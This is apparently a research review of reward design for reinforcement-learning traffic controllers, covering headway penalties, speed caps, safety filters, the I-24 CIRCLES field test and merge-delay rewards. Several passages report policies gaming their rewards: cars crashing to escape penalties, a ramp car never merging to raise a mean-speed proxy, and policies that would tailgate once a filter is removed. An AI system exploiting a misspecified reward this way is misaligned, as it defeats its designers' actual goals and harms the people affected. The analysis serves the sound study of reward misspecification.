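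An earlier result gives some support to the new reward. In *PeRP*, Hasan and colleagues trained residual policies with no headway term. Their reward was the driver's speed minus the difference between that speed and the speed advised by the base policy. Each extra m/s therefore earned two points below the advised speed and nothing above it. The plain residual policies raised average traffic speed by 2% or less, and the personalised ones by up to 4%.

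The 2024 gains were much larger, but the team had also increased residual training from 200 iterations to 1,000, raised the maximum correction from 6 to 10 m/s, and added reaction delays and larger speed errors to the simulated drivers. Any of these changes could have increased the gains, and the larger errors gave the residual policies more to correct.

### Is an equally short headway the right aim?

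Hasan and colleagues wanted the same short headway for every car, but later work suggests that one car should keep a much longer headway than the rest. In *Emergent Cooperative Driving Strategies*, Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to drive all the cars on a 220 m ring. In tests with 22 cars, most followed closely while one left a long gap that absorbed disturbances. The reward penalised each car for departing from a target headway, so the long gap lowered that car's reward. The gap may have been a quirk of training rather than learned cooperation.

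The arrangement also works with ordinary simulated drivers. Korbmacher and colleagues put 20 IDM drivers on a 201 m ring. Waves persisted and traffic averaged 3.66 m/s when all of them aimed for a time gap of 1 s. When one driver aimed for 4 s and the other 19 for 0.84 s, the average target was still 1 s, but the waves died out and traffic averaged 4.06 m/s, about the ring's equilibrium speed.

They explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the equilibrium speed depends on the sum of the time gaps and stability depends on the sum of their squares. The squares of twenty 1 s gaps add up to 20. One gap of 4 s and 19 of 0.84 s have the same total length, but their squares add up to about 29.5, so traffic is more stable at the same speed. A reward that made all the headways equal would remove this advantage.

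### A test of the headway term

Researchers would isolate the effect of the headway term by training two groups of residual policies that differ only in the term's weight, 1 in one group and 0 in the other. Both groups would start from the same speed-only policies and have the same simulated drivers, range of corrections, penalty for changing the advice, and amount of training. A third group would be rewarded for the controlled vehicle's own speed, with the same penalty for changes, to show whether counting every vehicle's speed helps.

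Because training can be as erratic as Cho and colleagues found, each group would need many runs, with all the results reported, not only the best. If the congestion factor varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, 20 runs per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.45. In the 2024 simulations, the plain residual policies outperformed the speed-only ones by at least 0.59.

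The test would also have to measure tailgating. For each policy and for a run with no advice, it could record the controlled vehicle's shortest time headway, the share of time it spends below 1 s, and the number of collisions. On the ring, the groups with and without the headway term should perform similarly, unless the term makes crashing early earn more reward than driving on. A difference is more likely on an open road, where a column of cars can raise its reward by shortening the gaps between cars.

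## Does limiting the speeds the car may choose solve the problem?

A speed cap stops a car from closing in on the car ahead only if the cap is close to the equilibrium speed, which changes whenever a car joins or leaves the road. When Hasan and colleagues lowered the cap in 2024, the controlled car drove more steadily but more slowly. Safety filters, which override dangerous actions, can prevent crashes in a wider range of traffic. But they don't change the reward, so a car rewarded for its own speed still gains by following as closely as the filter allows.

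### How a cap makes room

A car can stay close to its leader only if it can go as fast as its leader. Suppose the leader alternates between 10 s at 13 m/s and 10 s at 5 m/s as waves pass. A follower that drives at its cap of 9 m/s drops back 40 m while the leader is fast and makes up that distance while the leader is slow. If it has enough headway to start with, it never has to brake, and the driver behind follows a car moving at a steady 9 m/s.

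The extra headway comes from the other cars. IDM drivers keep shorter headways at lower speeds, so if the controlled vehicle holds the ring slightly below its equilibrium speed, the others move closer together and leave more free road in front of it. On the 640 m ring with 40 cars and a cap of 8.5 m/s, the other 39 drivers keep headways of about 10.5 m each, or 411 m in total. That leaves the controlled vehicle 29 m of the 440 m of free road, compared with 11 m at the equilibrium speed, so a 5% reduction in speed more than doubles its headway.

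Under such a cap, the speed-only reward does no harm on this ring, because the policy that earns the most reward always advises the capped speed. But that leaves nothing to learn, and a designer could have set the same speed limit by hand.

A speed cap above the equilibrium speed doesn't create room in front of the car. At 10 m/s, a car following traffic that moves at 8.96 m/s closes an 11 m headway in about 11 s.

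### What the designer has to know

The best constant speed on Hasan and colleagues' 40-car ring was 8.65 m/s, but that speed is of little use on the same road with a different number of cars. The table shows the IDM formula's results for three car counts on the 640 m ring.

| Cars | Average headway | Equilibrium speed | Effect of a 10 m/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16.3 m | 14.0 m/s | Slows everyone by 28% |
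| 40 | 11.0 m | 9.0 m/s | Lets the car close an average gap in 11 s |
| 50 | 7.8 m | 5.8 m/s | Lets the car close an average gap in 2 s |

With 30 cars, the other drivers settle about 12 m apart at 10 m/s, and the controlled vehicle has 140 m of empty road ahead of it. On a highway with several lanes, other drivers would soon fill that gap. With 50 cars, the cap hardly restricts the controlled vehicle.

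The designer also has to know how people drive. If the simulated drivers kept 1.5 s behind their leaders instead of 1 s, the equilibrium speed of the 40-car ring would fall from 9 to 6 m/s. Real drivers in the Arizona field test went faster than the IDM predicts, so a cap taken from the formula would have slowed them by a quarter.

Even a cap set at the correct equilibrium speed may not calm the traffic. Wu and colleagues gave FollowerStopper a fixed target speed, which works much like a cap, and found that it often failed to calm the traffic even when the target was well below equilibrium. On their 260 m ring, the highest target that worked was 14% below equilibrium. But Hasan and colleagues' best constant speed is almost exactly the equilibrium speed of their ring, so the necessary margin evidently differs between set-ups.

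A car could set its own limit from its recent average speed, as the PI controller does. But Wu and colleagues found that this controller, when tuned for the 260 m ring, quickly got worse on more crowded rings, where traffic moved almost as slowly as with no control.

### Caps of 35 and 10 m/s compared

In their 2023 paper, Hasan and colleagues treated the speed cap as a setting to tune. An appendix to their 2024 paper compares speed-only policies trained with caps of 35 and 10 m/s, using the same imperfect simulated drivers as the main experiment.

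| Hold time | Congestion factor, cap 35 → 10 | Average speed (m/s) | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6.83 → 6.04 | 7.29 → 6.10 | 3.06 → 1.61 |
| 7 s | 6.56 → 5.66 | 6.98 → 5.71 | 2.25 → 1.54 |
| 10 s | 6.00 → 6.11 | 6.39 → 6.16 | 2.36 → 1.65 |

The lower cap made the car's speed steadier at every hold time, but also reduced its average speed. The congestion factor improved only with 10-second holds, and only by 0.11. Scores varied by more than 2 from run to run, so over 100 runs a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The losses with shorter holds are too large to attribute to chance.

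The capped policies behaved much like constant advice of 8.65 m/s and, like it, worked poorly with slow drivers. A driver who goes 7.5 m/s slower than advised can't average much more than 2.5 m/s if the advised speed is capped at 10 m/s. With the higher cap and 5-second holds, the same kind of driver averaged 3.9 m/s, because the policy could advise a higher speed.

The cap doesn't restrain fast drivers much either, since it limits only the advised speed. A driver who adds 7.5 m/s to advice of 10 m/s aims for 17.5 m/s, nearly twice the equilibrium speed, and will spend the whole trial right behind the car in front.

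The comparison doesn't show whether the cap prevented tailgating, because it includes no headways. The steadier speeds also have a simpler explanation, since the advised speed can't change by more than 10 m/s when the list of speeds ends at 10 m/s. If the list kept the 18 speeds that the group used in 2023, the lower cap also reduced the step between them from 2.1 to 0.6 m/s, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lower maximum.

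Hasan and colleagues add that the capped policies "break when paired with a human driver". They saw this in a pilot study with three people, but they give no figures and don't describe what went wrong. One reason they give for leaving the capped policies out of the main study is that these policies can't suggest higher speeds. That fits the simulated results, in which slow drivers needed advice well above 10 m/s.

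The best simulated scores at all three hold times came from residual policies built on the capped ones, although their lead over the best uncapped policy was at most 0.16. This lead may not support combining a cap with the new reward, because the residual policies seem to have advised speeds above the cap. According to the paper, the simulation always clipped advice to the cap. If it had, drivers who undershoot by 7.5, 5 and 2.5 m/s could have reached only about 2.5, 5 and 7.5 m/s, and the average over all types of driver would have been about 6.7 m/s. The residual policies averaged 7.6 to 7.9 m/s, so their corrections of up to 10 m/s must have raised the advice above the cap, probably for the drivers who needed it.

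### Overrides, filters and coarser choices

Traffic simulators often restrict a car's behavior independently of its policy. Flow lets researchers add fail-safes that change a vehicle's action before it takes effect. In Hasan and colleagues' simulations, SUMO used the IDM to adjust the speed the driver had chosen. A policy may therefore look safe in simulation because the simulator prevents the car from tailgating.

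A minimum-headway filter does the same thing explicitly. Zhou and colleagues' filter makes the smallest correction to the learned acceleration that satisfies its safety rules. The rules use a *control barrier function*, which measures how far the car is from the edge of the safe region. The car may move towards the edge, but it must approach more slowly as it gets closer.

Suppose a car must keep a time headway of at least 0.3 s, and its safety margin, the distance beyond the required gap, may shrink by at most its own size per second. At 15 m/s, the car needs a gap of 4.5 m. If it is 6 m behind a leader travelling at 13 m/s, its margin is 1.5 m and may shrink by at most 1.5 m/s, but the gap is closing at 2 m/s. Braking at 1.7 m/s² fixes this because the required gap then falls by about 0.5 m/s. The filter therefore raises a proposed braking rate of 1 m/s² to 1.7 m/s² but leaves a proposed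 rate of 3 m/s² unchanged.

This filter works at any traffic density, and its designer doesn't need to know the equilibrium speed. Unlike a cap, the filter has to predict how the people driving behind will react, because Zhou and colleagues also want to protect them from running into the controlled car.

A designer can also give the policy fewer actions to choose from. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in Flow with a faulty proxy reward, while the true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration. They rounded each acceleration the policy chose to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1 m/s², for example, a choice of 0.4 m/s² became zero. As they made the step smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly level while the true reward fell.

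Finer control therefore didn't improve the policy's proxy score, but it did lead to behaviour that was worse for traffic. One possible reason is that finer actions allow more ways to reach the same proxy score, and nothing in training favours the ones the designers would prefer. The test used a single network size, and it left fewer actions across the whole range, whereas a cap removes only the highest speeds. The result supports the general idea that restrictions can limit the damage from a bad reward, but provides little evidence about speed caps in particular.

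### Does an override remove the incentive or hide it?

Suppose a filter reduces every requested speed above 9 m/s to 9 m/s, and the reward is the car's actual speed. Requests for 12 m/s and 35 m/s then earn the same reward, so training does not favor the lower one. A policy could end up always requesting 35 m/s. Its driving would look sensible while the filter was on, but it would close in on the car ahead as soon as someone switched the filter off.

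Whether this happens depends partly on the learning algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved that some algorithms learn as if the overrides didn't exist, while others adapt to them.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers needn't worry about this if they always keep the filter on. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment and leaves the reward unchanged. It proves that the best policy in this filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. The proof assumes that the filter catches every unsafe action and blocks nothing else, and that the environment doesn't change. The guarantee applies to the policy only when it runs with the filter.

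On a long single-lane road, the safe policy that earns the most under a speed-only reward is to follow at the shortest headway the filter permits. A perfect filter would therefore prevent the car from crashing, but the car would never absorb a stop-and-go wave because it would have no spare headway.

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside walls. Their strictest filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a safe fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the robot could still reach a known safe state, such as standing still. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs on each task, and the trained policies did at least as well as unfiltered ones. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of danger, reduced violations but did not eliminate them.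 Neither task included other traffic, and stopping is less safe for a car with a tailgater behind it than for a lone robot.

Some policies learn to act in ways that their safety filter has to correct less often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a drifting car whose filter made large changes to the planned path early in training, but fewer corrections later, as the policy proposed smoother paths. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that robot policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, and calls it critical to use the same filter during and after training. *FAITH* (2026) relies on the same kind of adaptation and puts no safety term in the task reward, so that the policy doesn't have to trade safety against performance.

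None of these three systems had to smooth traffic, and fewer overrides don't prove that a policy would be safe without the filter. A drifting car that has to stay on its path gains little by choosing actions that the filter must correct, since the filter helps it stay there, but a car rewarded only for speed gains from every metre the filter lets it move closer to the car ahead. Switching the filter off in simulation and measuring the headways would test the policy directly. Recording the size of the corrections during normal driving would also help, since a policy that still needs large ones at the end of training is relying on the filter.

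Adding a filter only after training causes a different problem. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies that did not account for their filter kept triggering it, and the system oscillated between the two. In a line of cars, a vehicle that repeatedly surges and brakes would create the waves it was meant to remove.

The filter can also have a badly chosen reward. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter on a sum of five terms. One is a fixed penalty for breaking a safety limit, however badly, and another is a penalty that grows with the square of the filter's correction. If the fixed penalty were 10 and the weight on the squared correction were 1, a correction of 4 units would carry a penalty of 16, so the filter would score better on that step by allowing the violation. The other three terms may prevent this, but someone still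 has to choose the weights.

A learned filter must also be trained on dangerous situations. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes one for human-driven race cars in a simulator. The car stood still after each reset, so ordinary training produced few near-crashes. The team therefore brought the car up to speed and pushed it into hazardous states. A filter trained on a ring of gentle IDM drivers would also have too few emergencies to learn from.

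### Restriction or a better reward?

Setting a speed cap requires the most knowledge of the traffic, because the designer has to know the equilibrium speed and update it whenever the traffic changes. For a headway filter, the designer has to know the car's braking ability and reaction delay, which stay much the same when the traffic changes. Setting the threshold for a small-headway penalty requires similar knowledge, and the designer also has to choose a weight large enough to affect the car's behavior.

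A fixed speed cap holds the car back when traffic is light and allows tailgating when traffic is heavy. A policy with a broader reward and varied training can adjust to changes in density. Wu and colleagues trained such policies without a cap and tested them on rings of 210 to 290 m, a wider range than in training. The equilibrium speed rises from about 2.5 to 6.2 m/s over that range, and the policies kept traffic close to it throughout. A headway filter keeps the car safe at any of these densities but doesn't make the car smooth out traffic.

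Restrictions are much easier to check than rewards. Anyone can read the list of speeds and confirm that it stops at 10 m/s, although the limit holds only if nothing downstream adds to the advice, as the residual policies apparently did. An engineer can also test a simple headway rule against recorded braking. Nobody knows what behavior a reward will produce until a policy has been trained on it, and reading the formula can mislead, as it does with Hasan and colleagues' penalty on every vehicle's headway.

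## How do controllers built for real highways reward speed and spacing?

Recent highway controllers don't reward a car for its own speed alone. Two built for a 2022 test near Nashville include fuel use in the reward, mostly that of other cars. A General Motors design includes every vehicle's delay, and a 2026 system includes the average speed on each stretch of road. All of them rely on something outside the reward, such as the car's own cruise control, to prevent very close following. The Nashville team had more trouble with headways that were too long, because a policy can save fuel by falling back and the fuel reward doesn't limit how far.

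### A hundred cars on I-24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a collaboration among several American universities, sent 100 Nissan Rogues into the morning rush on Interstate 24. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the learned controllers and calls the test the largest of its kind as of 2023. People steered while the computer controlled speed. The cars did not communicate with each other, but a central server, the speed planner, sent each one a target speed. The planner used commercial data that averaged all lanes over stretches of 500 to 800 m and arrived about three minutes late, so it could show roughly where traffic was slow but could not locate individual traffic waves.

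The team developed two controllers. One sets the car's acceleration directly, which only a few of the available cars allowed. The other, which the team deployed, operates the car's factory-installed adaptive cruise control much as a driver would. It selects a set speed and one of three following-distance settings, equivalent to time headways of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 s.

The deployed policy did not receive the distance to the car ahead, so that it could work with as many vehicle types as possible. It received the car's speed, the planner's target speed and recommended maximum headway, the current cruise settings, and a yes-or-no signal for a vehicle within about 80 m. Above 60 mph, a second network took over, which also received the last six accelerations. From the yes-or-no signal alone, the policy could not distinguish a headway of 5 m from one of 75 m. The factory cruise control still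 measured the headway and braked when necessary.

The policy could use the set speed to absorb a wave. If the leader pulls away at 40 mph and the set speed is 30 mph, the car stays at 30 mph and its headway grows. But the team kept the set speed between 20 and 73 mph, and 20 mph is almost exactly the equilibrium speed of the 40-car ring. In traffic that never exceeds 20 mph, the set speed has no effect, and the car follows its leader at the chosen time headway.

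After feedback from drivers, the team also kept the set speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second.

### Five versions of the reward

Jang and colleagues record how the reward changed and what each version did in simulation.

| Version | What the reward subtracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car's own fuel use and squared acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid further penalties, and opened long headways |
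| 2 | The same, plus a fixed penalty for a headway outside a permitted range | More crashes and long headways; most policies worsened fuel economy |
| 3 | As in version 2, but with the fuel use of the car and the 24 behind it | No crashes; 20% more miles per gallon overall; headways at the permitted maximum |
| 4 | As in version 3, plus a small penalty that grows with headway | Reasonable headways; 23% more miles per gallon |
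| 5 (deployed) | Squared acceleration, departure from the target speed, fuel use of all 25 cars, and a headway outside the range | Reasonable headways; 23% more miles per gallon |

Version 1 shows that policies learn to crash when every step of driving loses points. Version 2 added the usual remedy, a constant reward of 1 per step, but the crashes continued, perhaps because the penalties still exceeded 1 on many steps.

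The change from version 2 to version 3 is close to a direct comparison between rewarding a car for its own results and rewarding it for everyone's. Under version 2, some policies saved fuel for the controlled car but not for the traffic as a whole. Under version 3, fuel economy improved by 27% for the controlled car and 20% for the whole group. The broader reward may not explain all of the improvement, because version 3 also gave the policy the leader's past speeds and used longer training episodes. In a short episode, fuel savings by the last drivers in the line come too late to be counted.

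The deployed reward is

reward = 1 − c₁ × acceleration² − c₂ × (speed − target speed)² − c₃ × average fuel use − c₄ × (1 if the headway is outside the range, otherwise 0)

Jang and colleagues do not report values for the four weights. Their reward depends on speed only through its difference from a target, so it penalizes driving 2 m/s too fast as much as driving 2 m/s too slowly. A car already at the target speed gets no extra reward from this term by moving closer to the car ahead.

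### The weights and limits of the acceleration controller

For the other controller, the numbers are public. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use

reward = −0.06 × average fuel use − 0.02 × acceleration² − 0.6 × (1 if the headway is outside the range, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × time headway

The average again covers the controlled car and 24 followers, so the controlled car's own fuel use has a weight of one twenty-fifth. The last term penalizes large headways, but only when the headway is above 10 m and the speed is above 1 m/s.

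Two overrides enforce the permitted range. The car must accelerate at 1.5 m/s² once its headway exceeds 120 m or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer. It must brake at 3 m/s² when the headway is too short, which for a car moving at its leader's speed means

shortest headway = 6 m + 0.8 s × speed

The minimum gap is 30 m at 30 m/s and 13.2 m at 9 m/s when the controlled car matches its leader's speed, and each 1 m/s of closing speed adds 6 m. The rule requires a time to collision of at least 6 s, but the team deliberately overstates the controlled car's speed when calculating it. The rule therefore restrains a car even when it matches its leader's speed, unlike Zhou and colleagues' time-to-collision penalty. The limit suits highways better than crowded rings, because it would make the controlled car brake in perfectly smooth traffic on the 40-car ring, where evenly spaced cars are 11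 m apart.

Within the range, the reward barely discourages a long headway. A car at 9 m/s that drops back from 20 m to 60 m loses 0.022 points per step, about as much as it loses by braking at 1 m/s². A car that leaves the range loses 0.6 points, 27 times as much. Lichtlé and colleagues penalise the overrides so that the policy doesn't learn to depend on them.

An upper limit on headway is necessary because a car can minimise its fuel use by stopping. A longer gap also gives a moving car more room to absorb waves, which saves fuel for the traffic behind it. Lichtlé and colleagues found that savings rose with the maximum headway they allowed, but throughput usually fell because the road carried fewer cars. Other drivers also cut into long gaps, which removes the spare room and can force the controlled car to brake. Jang and colleagues add that headways have to be socially acceptable. If a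 car leaves 120 m of empty road ahead of it in a traffic jam, the driver behind has little reason to think the gap is useful.

### Savings in simulation

Lichtlé and colleagues trained both controllers in a single-lane simulator. A lead car replays a speed recording from I-24, the controlled car follows it, and human drivers simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model follow the controlled car. The team trained on 50-second pieces of four recordings and tested on six others, with 200 vehicles behind the lead car.

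With 4% of the vehicles under control, average miles per gallon rose by between 4% and 20%. The smallest gain came in free-flowing traffic, which had no waves to remove, and the largest in a recording with many waves. When simulated drivers could cut in and out at rates fitted to I-24 data, the largest gain fell from 20% to 15%, with a 5% loss of throughput, and the gain on another recording fell from 17% to 8%. Removing the speed planner had a smaller effect, reducing the 20% gain to 17%.

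Jang and colleagues tested the deployed controller in three kinds of traffic, also with 4% of the vehicles controlled. Where the table gives two results, they come from two versions of the speed planner.

| Traffic | Miles per gallon | Throughput | Average speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 → 34.6 | 525 → 602 | 11.6 → 12.7 |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 → 46.0 or 49.2 | 2,039 → 2,073 or 2,095 | 40.1 → 39.3 or 39.2 |
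| Free flow | 36.9 → 36.8 | 2,136 → 2,171 or 2,168 | 71.9 → 72.1 or 72.2 |

Fuel economy improved by between 0% and 30% depending on the traffic, and by 9% on another recording of congested traffic. No single figure therefore represents the savings well, and neither paper gives error ranges for them.

The free-flow results would have been very different if the team had used the low-speed network everywhere. In free flow, that network cut fuel use per mile by 25% to 29%, but it did so by slowing traffic from 72 mph to 52 or 47 mph. Counting every vehicle's fuel use did not prevent this slowdown. Switching to a separate network at 60 mph solved the problem.

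### What the road data show

Measurements from the road are much less conclusive. They depend on I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras on 110-foot poles along 4.2 miles of the highway, with software that turns the video into a track for each vehicle. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes the system in its account of learned speed limits on the same highway.

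Jang and colleagues compared traffic at different distances behind a controlled car. They sampled one in every thousand data points from 7 to 8 a.m. on the Friday of the test and fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to the speeds and accelerations of the slower traffic. The determinant of the curve's covariance matrix, which measures how widely the points scatter, was 10.23 up to 300 m behind a controlled car and 14.40 from 300 to 600 m behind. The area the points cover is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller near the controlled cars.

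Successful smoothing would produce this pattern, but the comparison has no error range and other explanations are possible. For example, a stretch of road with no controlled car for the next 300 m may be more or less crowded than one with a controlled car nearby. Speeds and accelerations also covered a smaller range on Friday than on Tuesday, before the learned controllers ran, but Friday's traffic may have been easier to begin with.

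The team also changed the controllers during the week, trying out new versions for the following day. Early on, the software could wrongly switch control off when a car stood still in a jam, the kind of traffic the test was about. This happened because the software allowed control only on westbound trips and judged direction from small changes in GPS position. The team deployed its final replacement only at the end of the test. The 9% fuel saving that Jang and colleagues report in their conclusion comes from simulation.

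Hayat and colleagues studied a single car from the same test, but it followed a hand-designed formula, so their result provides no evidence about learned rewards. The published version of their analysis dates from January 2025, according to CSL@Vanderbilt's *Smoothing Methods*, a publication list from one of the participating universities.

### Asking cruise control for more room

A learned policy can also control spacing directly, without a headway term in its reward. *Cooperative Cruising* (Veksler, Hornstein et al., 2024), a project of General Motors and the University of California, Berkeley, presents a central controller that sends time headways to cars approaching a merge. Each car's own safety-certified cruise control then adjusts the distance. The headway can be set from 1.5 s, the default, to 6 s, so the policy can only increase the gap from its default. At the 70 mph speed limit,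 this is a range of 47 to 188 m.

Longer headways leave room for merging cars, so drivers already on the highway don't have to brake for them. A lower speed limit ahead of the merge has a similar effect, but it soon wears off, because the flow out of the slow section recovers once enough cars have bunched up inside it. A time headway limits the flow for as long as it applies. If every car in a lane stays at least 3 s behind the one in front, fewer than 1,200 cars an hour can pass, however closely traffic has packed together upstream.

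The reward measures delay:

reward = (1/C) × sum over vehicles of (speed − speed limit) / speed limit × length of the step

C is a constant that keeps the numbers small. A car at half the speed limit loses half a second of progress every second, and a stationary car loses a full second. The sum includes cars still waiting to enter the simulated road, which count as stationary. Otherwise the policy could raise the average speed by keeping cars out.

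Veksler and colleagues simulated 2 km of I-24 with a merging side road. Every 2.5 s, the policy received the average speed and density of 21 road segments and set a time headway for each of the two segments before the merge. They compared the policy with ordinary traffic and with the best fixed time headway they could find, in 30 runs per setting.

On a single-lane highway, the learned policy raised average speed by up to 13%, and it outperformed the fixed headway once at least 40% of the cars followed its requests. On a four-lane highway, the gain was at most 7%, but the learned policy was better at every share of controlled cars tested, from 20% upward. The fixed headway helped there only when that share was low or 100%. The learned policy's 13% and 7% gains both required every car to take part, far more than the 4% in the Nashville simulations.

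No cars crashed, but the simulation doesn't test the design's main safety feature. It represents cruise control with the Intelligent Driver Model, which reacts without delay. Gunter and colleagues found that commercial systems can amplify disturbances, so real cars suddenly asked to leave more room might brake and start a traffic wave. Veksler and colleagues say the vehicle models need calibrating with real data before anyone deploys the system.

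### One speed for each stretch of road

The policy in *Self-Regulating Cars* (Bhardwaj, Asim and colleagues, 2026) divides a highway near Mainz, Germany, into 12 stretches of a few kilometres each and sets a maximum speed for each one every minute. It does not control individual headways. In the main version, the limit is 30, 45 or 60 km/h. Drivers could receive the limit through a phone.

For each stretch of road, the reward is the average speed times a constant, minus a large penalty if the density exceeds a critical value. The paper doesn't give values for the constant or the penalty. The reward doesn't include headway, but density determines the average headway, so the penalty works like a penalty for small headways across the whole stretch. The policy can lower the density by slowing the traffic that feeds into the stretch. But at a given density, the penalty is the same whether one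 car is tailgating or all the cars are evenly spaced. It is also the same size whether the density is slightly or far above the critical value.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained one policy on heavy traffic and another on light traffic, then tested both in heavy traffic. The policy trained on light traffic could choose 20, 40 or 60 km/h. The ± figures show the spread over five runs.

| Measure | No control | Trained on heavy traffic | Trained on light traffic |
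|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that finished their trip | 2,227 ± 19 | 2,338 ± 16 | 2,292 ± 34 |
| Average speed (km/h) | 13.2 ± 0.4 | 13.2 ± 0.2 | 13.1 ± 0.1 |
| Average delay (s) | 571 ± 7 | 527 ± 9 | 499 ± 8 |
| Average travel time (s) | 780 ± 7 | 793 ± 9 | 783 ± 6 |
| Total stops (thousands) | 65.4 ± 1.7 | 71.6 ± 4.2 | 63.7 ± 1.4 |

The paper's summary reports 5% more throughput, 13% less delay and 3% fewer stops, but these results come from two different policies. The first increased throughput but also increased stops by 9%. The second produced the reductions in delay and stops.

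The reduction in delay is also misleading. The simulator measures delay against the time a trip would take at the driver's desired speed, so when a policy lowers that speed, the measured delay falls even if the trip takes just as long. Average travel time did not improve under either policy, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the raw delay figures aren't directly comparable. The extra throughput is the most convincing result, because the policies also reduced the number of vehicles left waiting to enter.

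Average speed stayed near 13 km/h, below the lowest speed that either policy could choose. The chosen speeds therefore had no effect in the worst congestion, and the policies must have worked by slowing traffic that was still moving freely. About 2,220 vehicles finished their trips when 25% of vehicles were controlled, no more than without control.

### Which choices did the teams test?

The four designs differ most in what stops a car from following too closely.

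| Design | Whose speed or fuel counts | How headway enters | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtlé and colleagues' acceleration controller | Fuel of the car and 24 followers | Small penalty that grows with time headway; large penalty outside a range | Forced braking and forced closing |
| Jang and colleagues' deployed controller | The same fuel, plus the car's departure from a target speed | Penalty outside a range; three cruise settings to choose from | Factory cruise control; set speed of 20 to 73 mph |
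| Veksler and colleagues' headway requests | Delay of every vehicle, including those waiting | As the action | Requests of at least 1.5 s; cruise control, which the simulation only approximates |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues' segment speeds | Average speed of each stretch | Only through density | None on headway beyond the simulated drivers' own behaviour |

The Nashville team searched systematically for the acceleration controller's weights. They trained each candidate setting four to eight times, each from a different random start, because some runs got stuck in poor policies. Jang and colleagues chose the limits less formally. They call 120 m an arbitrary large value, and they set the numbers in the braking rule so that two cars at 30 m/s would keep a time headway of 1 s.

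The team compared about a dozen candidate controllers in simulation to decide which to deploy. They also tried a policy that learned to imitate a hand-designed controller, so it needed no reward and no one had to choose weights. The hand-designed controller had access to live traffic data, while the policy used only what the car itself could measure. Over ten scenarios, the policy saved 14.5% of energy on average, compared with 16.6% for the hand-designed controller, but the team did not deploy it.

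Veksler and colleagues tested between two and five controlled segments and found no difference in performance, so they kept two, which trained faster. They adjusted how aggressively simulated drivers change lanes by looking at the resulting traffic patterns, although this setting strongly affects how much congestion a merge causes. They did not try other rewards, arguing that theirs follows directly from the measure they wanted to improve. Bhardwaj and colleagues varied the training traffic and the share of controlled vehicles, but not the reward.

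None of these teams reports training the same controller with and without its headway term. The closest comparison is between versions 3 and 4 of the Nashville team's controller. Version 4 added a small penalty for large headways, and the car stopped following at the longest headway it was allowed. But the team also gave the policy the planner's target speed in that version, so the penalty may not account for the whole change.

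## Is it enough to reward the speed of all vehicles?

Rewarding every vehicle's speed is enough on a single-lane ring, where no car can get far ahead of the others. It isn't enough at a merge or an intersection, because a policy there can raise the average speed by holding a few cars still, possibly including the one it controls, while many others go faster.

### The car that never merges

Pan and colleagues found this behaviour on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. The highway drivers followed the IDM, and a learned policy set the acceleration of controlled cars that had to merge from the ramp. The policy received the position and speed of each controlled car and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it. The designers wanted short commutes and gentle acceleration. Their proxy reward replaced commute time with the mean speed of the cars, which seems at first to favour short commutes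 too.

The team trained networks of widely different sizes on this proxy. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the controlled car on the ramp permanently. Mean speed rose because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. Mean commute time also rose, because the people on the ramp never finished their trips.

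Beyond a certain network size, the proxy reward abruptly rose and the true reward abruptly fell, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They judged a network with only four hidden units acceptable, so a designer who tested the reward on small networks might have seen nothing wrong with it.

The controlled car gives up its own journey so that other people can drive faster, which is almost the reverse of tailgating. A speed-only reward would discourage this because a stationary car earns nothing.

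### How speed and travel time come apart

An example with invented numbers shows how mean speed can improve while travel time gets worse. Ten cars each have to cover 1 km, nine on the highway and one from the ramp. If the ramp car merges at once, all ten drive at 20 m/s. If it waits, the other nine can drive at 25 m/s, and so can the ramp car once it sets off.

| What the ramp car does | Highway cars | Ramp car | Mean speed | Mean travel time |
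|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges at once | 20 m/s, 50 s | 20 m/s, 50 s | 20.0 m/s | 50 s |
| Waits 3.5 minutes | 25 m/s, 40 s | 4 m/s, 250 s | 22.9 m/s | 61 s |
| Waits an hour | 25 m/s, 40 s | 0.3 m/s, 3,640 s | 22.5 m/s | 400 s |

The mean speed here is the average of the ten cars' speeds over their own trips. However long the ramp car waits, it can lower this mean by at most 2 m/s, while the other nine cars raise it by 4.5 m/s. The wait can increase the mean travel time without limit, and that mean is worse than with an immediate merge once the ramp car takes more than 140 s.

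A queue on the ramp would eventually lower the mean speed. Once three cars are stationary on the ramp while nine others move at 25 m/s, the mean is 18.75 m/s, below the 20 m/s of merging traffic. But this works only if the simulation counts every car in the queue, including any that don't fit on the simulated ramp. Veksler and colleagues avoided the problem in their merge reward by counting cars still waiting to enter as stationary.

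None of this can happen on a single-lane ring, so the success of all-vehicle rewards there is weak evidence about merges.

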